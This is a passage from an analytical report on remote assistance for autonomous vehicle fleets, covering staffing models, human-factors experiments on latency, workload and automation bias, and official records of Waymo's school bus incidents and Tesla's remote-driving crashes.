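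This rate is a ceiling, not an estimate. It assumes that all 70 people work without a pause, day and night, and no company that wanted quick answers would staff its centre so tightly. If Waymo's assistants spend a tenth of their time on requests, the rate is one per 28 miles. The ceiling also depends on how long each request is assumed to take. It would be one per 0.9 miles at 10 seconds a request and one per 11 miles at two minutes. The ceiling does not limit the number of requests the vehicles send, because those that the software resolves first may take very little staff time.

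*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites a press report that vehicles run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. Waymo's ceiling falls in the same range, but this is not evidence that its cars request help as often as Cruise's did.

### What a surge does to the queue

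Erlang C does not apply when requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, because the queue keeps growing. Subtracting capacity from demand gives the rate of growth instead. At 30 seconds each, 70 workers can complete 140 requests a minute. If 170 arrive every minute, only 21% above capacity, the queue grows by 30 a minute and reaches 600 after 20 minutes. A new request then waits more than four minutes while those 600 clear at 140 a minute. If demand then falls to half of capacity, the queue still takes almost nine minutes to disappear.

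The example is simplified in that it starts with no queue, keeps both rates constant, sends every request to a person and brings in no extra staff. Real waits would be shorter if supervisors also answered requests or if vehicles solved some of their own problems while they waited. The size of the fleet also limits the surge, since 170 requests a minute for 20 minutes is 3,400 requests, more than one for each of the 3,000 vehicles Waymo had in February.

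The example also leaves out other factors that would make the waits longer. Stopped vehicles can block other vehicles, which then send requests too. Unfamiliar situations also take longer to understand, and this has the largest effect in the example. If handling time rises from 30 seconds to 45, capacity falls to 93 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, more than 1,500 requests are waiting, and a new one waits over 16 minutes, nearly four times as long as with 30-second handling.

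### Published staffing models

In the best-known estimate, Goodall calculated how many remote workers it would take to support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. About 25 million vehicles would be on the road at the busiest hour of the day shift. Goodall assumed that each would need five minutes of help once every 397 hours, and that staff would work 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off. On these assumptions, the country would need 19,072 remote workers, less than 0.5 per cent of the 4.4 million Americans then employed as drivers.

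Goodall required that the chance of a vehicle needing help when nobody was free be no greater than the chance of an airline pilot falling ill at the controls. Tightening the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion added only 6.3% to the staff. The request rate affects staffing far more. If each vehicle needed help once an hour, handling the same five-minute requests would take 7.2 million people, more than all the professional drivers they might replace.

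The weak point is the request rate. Nobody had published real ones, so Goodall used the "disengagements" that companies report to California, which are occasions when a test vehicle leaves automated mode because its technology fails or its safety driver has to take over. Goodall acknowledged that these are not the same as requests for help, which appear to be far more common. Cruise reported one disengagement per 5,205 miles in 2018, but according to the later press report, its vehicles triggered remote help at least once every five miles. The two figures come from different years and kinds of operation, but those differences don't easily explain a factor of 1,000. The figure of 19,072 is best read as a demonstration of the method.

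Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) relied on the same California reports in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, so their staffing levels have the same problem. They studied a more elaborate form of help, in which software simulates many possible futures for a vehicle in difficulty and sends each one to a different worker, so that one vehicle's request creates a batch of tasks. They calculated that a fleet of 1,000 taxis would need at most 1,000 remote workers, even with batches of around 500 tasks.

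Hickert and colleagues based their calculation on merging traffic instead of disengagements. They reconstructed the traffic of one Wednesday in August 2018 at 1,097 motorway merge points in three Californian counties, and counted the automated vehicles that would need a supervisor while merging. A vehicle needed one whenever a collision within the next five seconds was physically possible. If a quarter of Los Angeles County's traffic were automated, at most 32 supervisors would be needed at any moment, compared with 5,067 if every automated vehicle had its own. Sharing supervisors reduced the number needed by more than 99% in all 27 scenarios. Combining the three counties' teams reduced it further, especially when the reliability target was strictest.

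This design has one advantage over help on request. The road layout and nearby traffic determine when a supervisor is called in, so a vehicle that has confidently misread the scene still gets one. But the model covers only merging, and Hickert and colleagues left breaks and task-switching time for later work. A supervisor who has just finished with one merge would have a few seconds to understand the next. A count of supervisors can't show whether people can do that, which is a question for the experiments on attention.

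Remote staff who drive the vehicles themselves can each support far fewer than the 43 vehicles per assistant that Waymo's figures imply, because a remote driver has to stay with a vehicle for as long as it is under remote control. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) includes a case in which 125 remote drivers replace 250 truck drivers, or one person for two vehicles. The saving comes from the gaps between trips, when a remote driver can switch to another truck instead of waiting with the first. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, studied the same question for ride-hailing with fewer remote drivers than cars. They distinguish three regimes, according to whether the supply of vehicles is short, intermediate or plentiful for the workload, so no single ratio suits every service.

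### When one event affects many vehicles

Most of these calculations treat requests as independent, meaning that one vehicle's need for help makes another's no more likely. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), which supplied the formula behind Hickert and colleagues' long-term staffing estimates, states this as a condition of its theorem. The assumption is reasonable for cars that meet odd arrangements of cones on different streets, but it fails when a flood, a faulty map update or a power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025 leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once.

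Daw and colleagues conclude that treating batches of requests as a higher rate of single requests always leads to too few staff. Suppose requests keep 35 workers busy on average. If they arrive independently, the number of workers needed at any moment has a standard deviation of about 6, and a manager who staffs for three standard deviations above the average needs 53 people. If the same requests arrive in groups of 20, the variance rises by a factor of (20 + 1)/2, the standard deviation becomes about 19, and the manager needs 93 people for the same amount of work. Seventy workers could easily handle the independent requests but would regularly be too few for the grouped ones. In Daw and colleagues' work, a batch is many tasks from one vehicle, but they suggest that rapid bursts of separate requests may behave similarly.

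Goodall's first model included a stress test that put an extra million vehicles on the road during an emergency such as a terrorist attack. During the busiest hour of the night shift, 57% of requests had to queue, but the average wait was only eight seconds. However, the test kept each vehicle's request rate at one per 397 hours, even though an attack would probably also make the roads harder to drive on.

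In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considered what would happen if officials closed Boston's roads and all 147,000 vehicles moving there needed a remote driver at once. The vehicles would outnumber the 19,072 workers meant to support the entire country by almost eight to one. Only about 4,800 of those workers would be on duty on average, because they would work four days on and four off, with two shifts a day. At five minutes a vehicle, they would need around two and a half hours to help every vehicle in Boston, even if they ignored the rest of the country.

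Pooling helps when busy periods don't coincide, so a pool that covers a single region is little help against this kind of event. A national pool does better if the cause is local, but a bad software update might reach every city on the same day.

Keeping enough staff for the busiest hour of the year would mean paying most of them to sit idle the rest of the time, so companies have to plan for requests that nobody answers in time. Interiano says that an Aurora truck that got no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A robotaxi in a city centre may have nowhere to pull over, particularly if other robotaxis nearby have stopped for the same reason.

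## Experiments on remote driving, attention and judgement

The staffing formulas leave out how well remote operators do their work. Researchers have studied this, mostly in simulators, by having people drive a distant car, answer its requests or watch several cars at once.

Much of what these experiments show about remote driving doesn't apply to remote assistance. Tenths of a second matter to someone steering a moving car by delayed video. For a remote assistant, who usually advises a car that has stopped or slowed down, the main risks are misunderstanding the scene and accepting a bad suggestion from the software.

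### Delay in remote driving

Delay makes steering harder because drivers constantly correct small errors. Suppose a remote driver sees the car drifting left and turns the wheel right. If the picture arrives late, the car still seems to be drifting, so the driver turns further. By the time the correction appears on the screen, the car is heading too far right and the driver has to correct again. The relevant delay covers the whole loop from the camera to the driver, back to the vehicle and through its steering. On a connection like Motional's, sending the signals would alone take 380 milliseconds.

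The 300-millisecond warning in Senator Markey's letter comes from a simulator study, *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), which tested 28 people in several driving scenarios. A latency of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse, and they lost confidence in remote driving as the study went on. The study doesn't show that a shorter delay is safe, or how many crashes a longer one would cause on a real street.

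Neumeier and colleagues also found that a variable delay did not consistently make driving worse. This is surprising because a driver can learn to allow for a constant delay but not for one that keeps changing. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), a study of the radio networks that carry the signals, instead concludes from earlier research that remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. The two findings may not conflict, because the result depends on which delays the researchers compare. A variable delay that is usually short could easily do less harm than a long constant one.

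*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) used software instead of a human driver. The software steered a simulated car 30 times at each of six latency settings, and because it always reacted in the same way, any change in its lane-keeping came from the delay. Performance fell non-linearly, so the same extra delay can do little harm at one level of latency and a lot at another. The results don't give a limit for human drivers, because a person who notices the car starting to weave will probably slow down, and this software couldn't adapt like that.

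Tests with real vehicles show that the steering system also adds delay, which a faster network would not remove. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared a remote driver's steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The total lag was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h.

That limit was their judgement after a few minutes of driving, but the arithmetic supports driving slowly. At 20 km/h a car covers 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, the same distance as in 300 milliseconds at 50 km/h. *Introducing ROADS* cites Cummings and colleagues, who had similarly argued that a remote person can safely take over a vehicle only if it has pulled over or is travelling below 10 mph, the same speed as Tesla's cap.

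The most realistic evidence comes from Las Vegas, where remote drivers drove through city traffic with a safety driver in the car. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 cases in which the safety driver intervened because of something the remote driver had done. The researchers classified the cases by severity and looked for harsh driving that might warn of an intervention. They identified latency as a problem, along with the loss of physical feedback, which remote drivers have to replace with what they see on the screen. The cases show how remote drivers go wrong in real traffic, but not how much better the same people would have driven from inside the car.

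### Joining a scene cold

An assistant who joins a scene with no prior knowledge of it has to build situation awareness from the beginning, by perceiving what is in the scene, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In the standard psychological account, people go through these stages in order.

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubted that people looking at a road work like this. They showed ten British drivers, recruited online, eight videos filmed from a car on motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets. When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Their answers mixed understanding and prediction instead of building one on the other. If assistants think the same way, a still picture or a list of detected objects may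 not be enough, because they need to see how things are moving.

Before the main study, a trial run with another ten people produced descriptions so uneven that the researchers added a worked example. Many participants were unsure what to say, and some of their remarks had little to do with driving. The instructions may have been unclear, but the trial is also weak evidence that ordinary licence holders don't automatically know what to look for in a video of someone else's drive.

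Showing people more of the scene doesn't necessarily help. In a later thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) developed a scored test of awareness and found that people did worse when they saw a rear-view picture as well as the view ahead. The extra picture may have drawn their attention away from the road in front. In another experiment in the thesis, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video in a headset instead of on a screen. Waymo's assistants see video from all of a car's exterior cameras, so the rear-view result is a good reason to test which of those pictures improve their answers.

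The German Aerospace Center has measured how long remote assistance takes. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), 34 engineers aged 23 to 31 handled requests from a simulated driverless shuttle in three scenarios. In one, the shuttle had stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, and the participant had to tell it to proceed. In another, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant set waypoints around it. In the third, the road was closed, and the participant chose one of several new routes.

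| Request | Time to accept it | Time to resolve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the shuttle to pass the puddle | 7 seconds | 33 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Choose a new route | 6 seconds | 46 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Set waypoints around the parked vehicle | 8 seconds | 51 seconds | 58 seconds |

These times are much longer than the "matter of seconds" that Waymo gives as its average. The German participants were new to a workstation with seven screens, and a practised worker who only has to click an answer would surely be faster. But the experimenter had already taken the participants through each scenario step by step, so the times don't show how long a worker needs when the cause of the trouble is unclear. The researchers also didn't report how often participants gave a wrong answer.

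The extra 100 milliseconds of latency for Waymo's overseas staff is only about a quarter of one per cent of the 41 seconds that the puddle case took.

They also cast doubt on schemes that call in a person moments before a possible crash. The German participants took more than five seconds, the margin in Hickert and colleagues' merging model, just to accept a request. A supervisor could be ready in time only if the system predicted the merge well in advance, which may be possible on a motorway, where the locations of the slip roads are known.

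### Watching and helping several vehicles

Most experiments on how many vehicles one person can handle have asked participants both to monitor the vehicles and to help them. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, studied only monitoring. Their 24 participants watched three, five, seven and nine simulated cars on the roads around Coventry, in 15-minute trials. When a car seemed stuck, the participant passed it to an imaginary colleague and went back to watching.

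Participants were most aware of what was happening when they oversaw five cars, and they monitored best with five to seven. They took 13 seconds to respond on average, according to Coventry University's press release on the study, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). A car at 25 mph covers about 145 metres in that time. But the cars in this experiment had stopped, and many would soon move off by themselves, so some of the 13 seconds was probably sensible waiting.

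According to the published abstract, people could manage temporary surges of up to nine cars without a significant fall in performance, but according to the press release, performance with nine "dropped considerably". Both could be true, because a study of 24 people can easily miss a real decline. The researchers chose that sample size for an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect, so they would miss an effect of that size one time in five. The abstract is the better guide to what they found, but it would be rash to staff a centre on the assumption that nine cars is a safe number.

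Participants with only three cars to watch tended to micromanage and called for help when none was needed, so having fewer cars did not improve their work in every respect. In a real centre, these habits would delay vehicles and add work for the colleagues who take the calls.

If each person monitored five to seven cars, Waymo would have needed about 430 to 600 people on duty at any moment to monitor its 3,000 vehicles continuously, instead of the 70 or so it had.

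Helping several vehicles at once is harder than watching them. In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 people aged 18 to 28 with no experience of remote control guided between one and four automated cars through roadworks. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. The software allowed up to seven at once, but the researchers stopped at four because their own tests had shown that four was already very demanding.

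Adding vehicles mainly caused delays. Each request waited longer for attention, and participants left more requests unresolved when time ran out. On average, they rated their workload at 5.5 out of 20 with one car and 9.5 with four. The cars' paths got only a little worse. Total deviation from the centre of the lane was four times as large with four cars as with one, about what one would expect if participants guided each car equally well, while a measure that averaged over the cars rose by a quarter. Leaving a car waiting was therefore the fastest way to get a bad result, and in this simulation a neglected car soon caused a traffic jam behind it.

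An older study of drones, *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found a similar gap between watching and acting. It concluded that one experienced operator could monitor the condition of up to 15 aircraft but control the missions of no more than three. The researchers warned that the number depends on the task and the level of automation, so these figures don't transfer to cars. But an operator can probably also monitor more cars than they can control.

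The German study tested the effect of workload by adding a memory task instead of more vehicles. Participants heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that. The harder version raised their workload rating from about 6.5 to 10.3 out of 21, and they felt less aware of the situation. They also took nearly seven seconds longer to resolve a request, but not significantly longer to accept one, so a manager who tracked only acceptance times would not have noticed the strain.

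The comparison is flawed because everyone first did the requests without a memory task, so they had more practice by the time it was added. This may be why people were slightly faster with the easy memory task than with none, though the difference could also be chance. If practice did help, the study underestimates how much distraction slows people down. The researchers suggest giving jobs such as talking to passengers to other staff, which seems sensible on this evidence.

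Later work from the same centre looks for ways to detect overload as it happens. Walocha, Valerio and colleagues (2025) studied bodily signs of workload in *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*. Schrank (2026), in *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, discusses a workstation that adapts to the state of the person using it. A remote operations centre with such a system could send the next request to somebody less busy.

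### Commands instead of a steering wheel

Instead of steering a vehicle over a network, a person can tell it what to do and let it steer itself. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a tablet interface with commands such as "Bypass from Left" and "Progress Slowly". Such commands avoid most of the latency problem because the vehicle uses its own sensors to make the rapid corrections.

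Fourteen people tried the design. Twelve had extensive experience of operating unmanned ground vehicles, and the other two had worked closely with operators to develop such systems. Each spent about 90 minutes on a video call, clicking through a prototype made of 175 screens. In the prototype, they dealt with police blocking a road, a merge into heavy traffic, and a static obstacle such as a tree. All but one thought commands were a realistic and desirable way to control a vehicle.

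The participants' criticisms are more useful than their endorsement. One participant guessed that commands would work in seven out of ten cases and the rest would still need manual driving. Five wanted the "Progress Slowly" command refined, and one of them asked whether the car would creep forward and stop or travel a fixed distance. Another said drawing a path meant creating "something static in a dynamic world", since the traffic may have moved by the time the car follows it. At least one participant misread the sign that showed who was in control and thought a passenger had taken over.

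Several participants wanted a 360-degree view or cameras they could point themselves. Mutzenich's result with the rear-view picture is a reason for caution, because the views people ask for do not always help them.

Tener and Lanir did not compare commands with a steering wheel. No one in their study drove a vehicle, and every command worked as the designers intended. Many of the participants came from a group of organisations developing control systems for automated vehicles, or were recruited through people in that group, so they may have been sympathetic to the idea. Tener and Lanir also argue that commands should be safer, and cite 0.41 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars against 2.78 for human drivers. But those figures compare software with people sitting in their own cars, so they don't show whether remote commands are safer than remote steering.

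*Introducing ROADS* describes a somewhat closer comparison by Brecht and colleagues, in which eight industry experts assessed six ways of helping a vehicle, including direct steering. The researchers recommended combining three of the others. In shared control, the person steers while software helps to avoid collisions. In collaborative planning, the person and the software work out the path together. In perception modification, the person corrects the software's view of the scene, for example by marking an object as harmless. Eight experts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the recommendation is consistent with the latency experiments.

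*Introducing ROADS* compared three kinds of guidance, without a steering condition. Participants could choose a path that the software proposed, click a series of waypoints or draw a line with the mouse. Choosing a proposed path led to the fewest missed requests, the shortest waits and the lowest workload, which participants rated at 6.1 out of 20, against 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing.

Some of that advantage came from the design of the test. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three inputs to get a car through the roadworks by choosing paths, but seven with waypoints and ten by drawing. The researchers also judged the result by how closely the car kept to the middle of a lane, and the proposed paths followed the lanes. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people approve a suitable path faster than they can draw one, but no evidence about how they behave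 when none of the proposed paths is suitable.

### Long quiet watches

Laboratory research since the 1940s has found that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half-hour. This is a serious concern for anyone who monitors a fleet that seldom goes wrong. It matters less for a remote assistant who waits for an alert, because the assistant doesn't have to notice the problem unaided. But the assistant may still be slow to concentrate after an hour with nothing to do.

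*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a review, argues that a shift with few requests could reduce vigilance. It also raises the opposite problem, that a new request may arrive while the worker is still dealing with an earlier one. These arguments are reasonable, but they come from research in other fields rather than measurements of remote staff at work.

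None of the vehicle experiments described here resembles a quiet shift. In Bogg and Birrell's study, each car produced a situation that might require help about once every ten minutes, so someone with nine cars faced one about every 67 seconds, and someone with three cars faced one about every three minutes. The needless calls for help when people had three cars suggest that underworked people become restless. A 15-minute trial can't show whether the same people would start to miss problems after six hours.

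Measuring how often people catch a rare, serious software error during a long, quiet shift would be expensive. If 24 people each worked an eight-hour shift containing one such error, the whole experiment would yield 24 observations. If 19 people caught the error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 60% and 90%. To get more observations per shift, researchers would have to add more errors, and then the shift would no longer be quiet. Companies are much better placed to do this work because they could insert test cases into ordinary shifts over many months.

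### When the machine suggests the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion or framing without enough checking. Remote assistance creates many opportunities for it, because the software controls when requests appear, what they contain and often which answers they offer. The German workstation displayed a suggested action with each request, such as "Give Clearance" for the puddle. Tener and Lanir's design displays the commands that suit the software's diagnosis most prominently, so the worker has to look elsewhere for other commands if the diagnosis is wrong.

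The most direct evidence that remote staff follow such cues comes from *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a further analysis of the Coventry experiment. It examined the information that came with each car's video, including a text message explaining why the car had stopped and a timer showing for how long. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a message asked for help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. No other cue affected their decisions as strongly.

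This shows that people relied on the messages, but doing so was sensible if the messages were usually correct. Measuring automation bias requires knowing what participants did when a message was wrong, and the two percentages don't separate out those cases.

In another part of the experiment, a coloured border around each video turned amber once a car had stood still for ten seconds. The researchers had told participants that amber meant the car had probably stopped only briefly, but they also expected the colour change to draw attention to cars that might be stuck. To test this, they left the border unchanged during one long stop in each trial and predicted that participants would miss more problems. Participants instead intervened more often, both in situations that might call for help and in ordinary delays, such as passengers getting in, because the amber border had been reassuring them.

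That reassurance is useful during an ordinary delay, but it discourages the worker from helping a car that is really stuck. Bogg and Birrell call the alert a "double-edged sword" and suggest that vehicles should confirm when all is well and send no confirmation when their confidence is low. But a vehicle that misread a scene with high confidence would also send the confirmation, making the worker even less likely to look for the mistake.

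The longer a car stood still in the experiment, the more likely participants were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. This strongly suggests that people eventually notice a stationary car whatever its message says. But every event in the experiment was a stop, so participants never had to notice that a moving car was about to do something wrong. The study therefore provides no evidence that people watching a fleet would catch such an error.

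Overall accuracy scores can hide automation bias. Suppose workers answer 100 yes-or-no questions and the software's suggestion is right in 95 of them. A worker who approves every suggestion without looking gets 95 right and corrects none of the five errors. A worker who ignores the suggestions and judges each scene with 90% accuracy gets, on average, only 90 right but corrects four or five of the errors. A company that scored both on correctness and speed would rate the first worker higher, even though that worker provided no oversight. To detect the difference, it would have to look separately at the cases in which the software was wrong.

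*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of studies of people working with automated systems, describes six in which participants responded to a machine's proposals. In one, they checked drone mission plans against rules they had been given earlier. In another, they played air traffic controllers who could accept or reject software's advice on keeping aircraft apart. Researchers could study remote assistance the same way, by asking participants about lane closures or a stopped school bus and making a known share of the suggested answers wrong. This would test for the kind of mistake that apparently occurred in Austin.

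### Training and the people in the experiments

None of these vehicle experiments compares trained remote staff with untrained ones, or experienced drivers with novices. The Las Vegas study recommends targeted training because of the mistakes it found, but it did not test whether training reduces them. The faster times in the later part of the German experiment could be a sign of learning, but they are weak evidence. The experiments therefore give no reason to prefer one company's hiring or training to another's.

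A brief introduction does not seem to be enough to teach people a system's features. In *Introducing ROADS*, participants who had used the system for about 80 minutes still asked for features it already had. One wanted to be able to reverse the car, which had been possible throughout, and another wanted to jump to the end of the path, which took a single click. People who overlook a control in a calm laboratory will probably also overlook it when four cars need help.

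The samples and sessions in the studies of assistance and monitoring differ a good deal from the work they are meant to represent.

| Study | Participants | Length of the work | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzenich and colleagues | 10 British drivers, recruited online | Eight short videos | One worked example |
| German Aerospace Center, 2023 | 34 engineers aged 23 to 31 | About 2.5 minutes per trial with the memory task | Under 10 minutes exploring the workstation, then a guided run through each scenario |
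| *Introducing ROADS* | 23 novices aged 18 to 28 | Up to 2 minutes per trial | Practice until confident |
| Tener and Lanir | 14 people with a background in remote operation | About 90 minutes with a prototype | Short briefing and free exploration |
| Bogg and Birrell | 24 experienced drivers with little monitoring experience | Four trials of 15 minutes | Instructions on the display |

Young, well-educated volunteers may do better than a real workforce in some ways. The participants in *Introducing ROADS* played video games for an average of 13 hours a week, which probably helped them with a task that they did with a mouse. They were also fresh and knew that something would happen within minutes, unlike a worker near the end of a 12-hour shift. Professionals should do better in other ways, because they have months of practice and know what their vehicles tend to get wrong.

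Simulators also distort the results, because the road and the software behave as the researchers intend and a mistake hurts nobody. *Introducing ROADS* left out latency to compare the interfaces fairly. The German participants knew that each request had a solution they had already practised. In a real centre, the right response may be to refuse to let the car proceed, or to admit that the video isn't clear enough to tell.

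These weaknesses affect the absolute numbers more than the comparisons. Most of the experiments tested the same people under every condition, so they are fairly good evidence that extra requests lengthen waits and that choosing a path is quicker than drawing one. They are much weaker evidence that a professional can watch seven cars or needs 41 seconds to deal with a puddle. The experiments also recorded delays and interventions far more often than wrong answers, so they can't supply the error rate that the companies have withheld.

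## Official records of crashes, violations and mass stoppages

Unlike the experiments, official records include mistakes that working remote staff made on real streets. The few such cases come mostly from accident investigators, the federal vehicle-safety regulator and a city hearing in San Francisco. Some describe what a worker did almost step by step, which makes them good evidence of how remote staff can fail. But a case usually enters the record only after something has visibly gone wrong, so these cases are poor evidence of how often such failures happen.

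### The wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the day was clear and dry. Accident investigators at the NTSB reconstructed what happened next from video.

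An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

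Until the answer arrived, the ADS had done better than the human drivers around it, because it had stopped, sent a request and stayed where it was. Help on request can't catch a mistake when the system is confident and doesn't ask, but here the ADS did ask. The remote assistant could have kept the car where it was, and didn't have to rush because the car was stationary. The assistant either couldn't see the signals properly or misjudged them.

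The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No." Its preliminary account doesn't describe what was on the assistant's screen or how long the answer took. The prompt may have been confusing, because it asked both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could answer either question. The assistant may also have glanced at the video while the strobing lights were dark, though the stop arms should have been harder to miss. Or the assistant may have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the bus was letting traffic through. These are guesses, but they matter because the remedies differ. Waymo could reword a bad prompt much faster than it could change a habit of glancing.

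All seven companies that wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case against them. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Waymo says its system can reject advice. The remote assistant in Austin supplied a fact rather than a path, so the ADS probably had little to check the answer against. If nobody was in front of the car, moving off would not have looked like a collision risk either. The case is enough to disprove the assurance as the companies gave it, though it can't show how often vehicles accept bad answers.

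Waymo could protect against this kind of error by favoring caution, since waiting too long behind a stop arm wastes a minute, while leaving too early could kill a child. The software could hold the car until the bus moved or folded its arms, or could require two assistants to agree. If each assistant were wrong once in 50 cases and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 2,500. The real improvement would be smaller because they would be watching the same video.

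Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither is likely to explain the error. Waymo requires local licences, so staff in Novi must have an American one, and the assistant was asked what was visible, not what Texas law required. The stop arms were out when the Waymo stopped and still out when it drove past, so even a picture several seconds old would have shown them. The error therefore had nothing to do with Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, and bringing all that work back to the United States would not have prevented it.

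In January 2024, two years before the Austin incident, a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed, *Forbes* reported that March. A moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell, without touching the car. Waymo has since changed its software and its remote staff's tools, so the case is weak evidence about current practice. But Austin was not the first time a remote worker's wrong answer had passed the vehicle's final check.

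### The other school bus cases

Waymo's cars have passed many other stopped school buses, and the published records do not attribute these violations to remote staff. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began investigating in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off.

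Waymo's explanation is in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have long had features to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the automated driving system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations. It updated all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 of them. The filing doesn't mention remote staff.

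If that explanation is complete, remote assistants had no chance to prevent these mistakes, because the ADS's confidence was high enough for it to proceed without requesting help. In Austin, the ADS did request help, and the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The traffic violation was the same, so counting citations doesn't separate software faults from human ones.

NHTSA has tried to separate them. A week before the recall, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how the automated driving system or a remote assistant decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked when each vehicle had requested help, for video showing any part that remote staff had played, and how Waymo designs the interface its assistants use and decides to change it. The last question was sensible, a month before the Austin incident, because the company is responsible for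 a confusing prompt even if a worker answers it wrongly.

The NTSB's investigation is still open. It also covers other incidents reported by Austin's schools, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not described any remote worker's role in those incidents. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would be published in 2027 or early 2028.

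On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's update was an adequate remedy and what caused the incidents that came after it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the update failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so "most" could mean a handful or dozens.

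News reports on the query also repeat that Austin's school district documented 19 violations. An NHTSA official had already quoted that figure to Waymo on 24 November 2025, in an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), so it doesn't include either of the January cases and can't be used to judge what happened after the update.

If the ADS was still driving on by itself in the later incidents, Waymo needs better software. If several of the cars had stopped and requested remote assistance, as in Austin, the update may have replaced a software error with a question that people sometimes answer incorrectly. The public documents don't show which is more common.

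### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote worker was moving the car. In all three, the car was travelling below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving.

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) collects 17 reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA. Two describe crashes that happened while a remote driver was in control. In July 2025, a car had stopped on the right-hand side of a street and its automated driving system failed to move it forward. A remote driver took control, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a remote driver took over another stopped car, drove straight on and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers.

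The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, the car had stopped at a dead end and needed help to get out. It went onto a grassy slope while a remote worker was assisting, then struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the worker kept trying to recover it. Nobody was hurt.

It is less clear whether the fence crash injured anyone. Electrek reported a minor injury from it in an earlier article, but the only narrative in Alvarez's collection that mentions an injury describes a different July crash, in which an SUV rear-ended a Tesla that was yielding to traffic.

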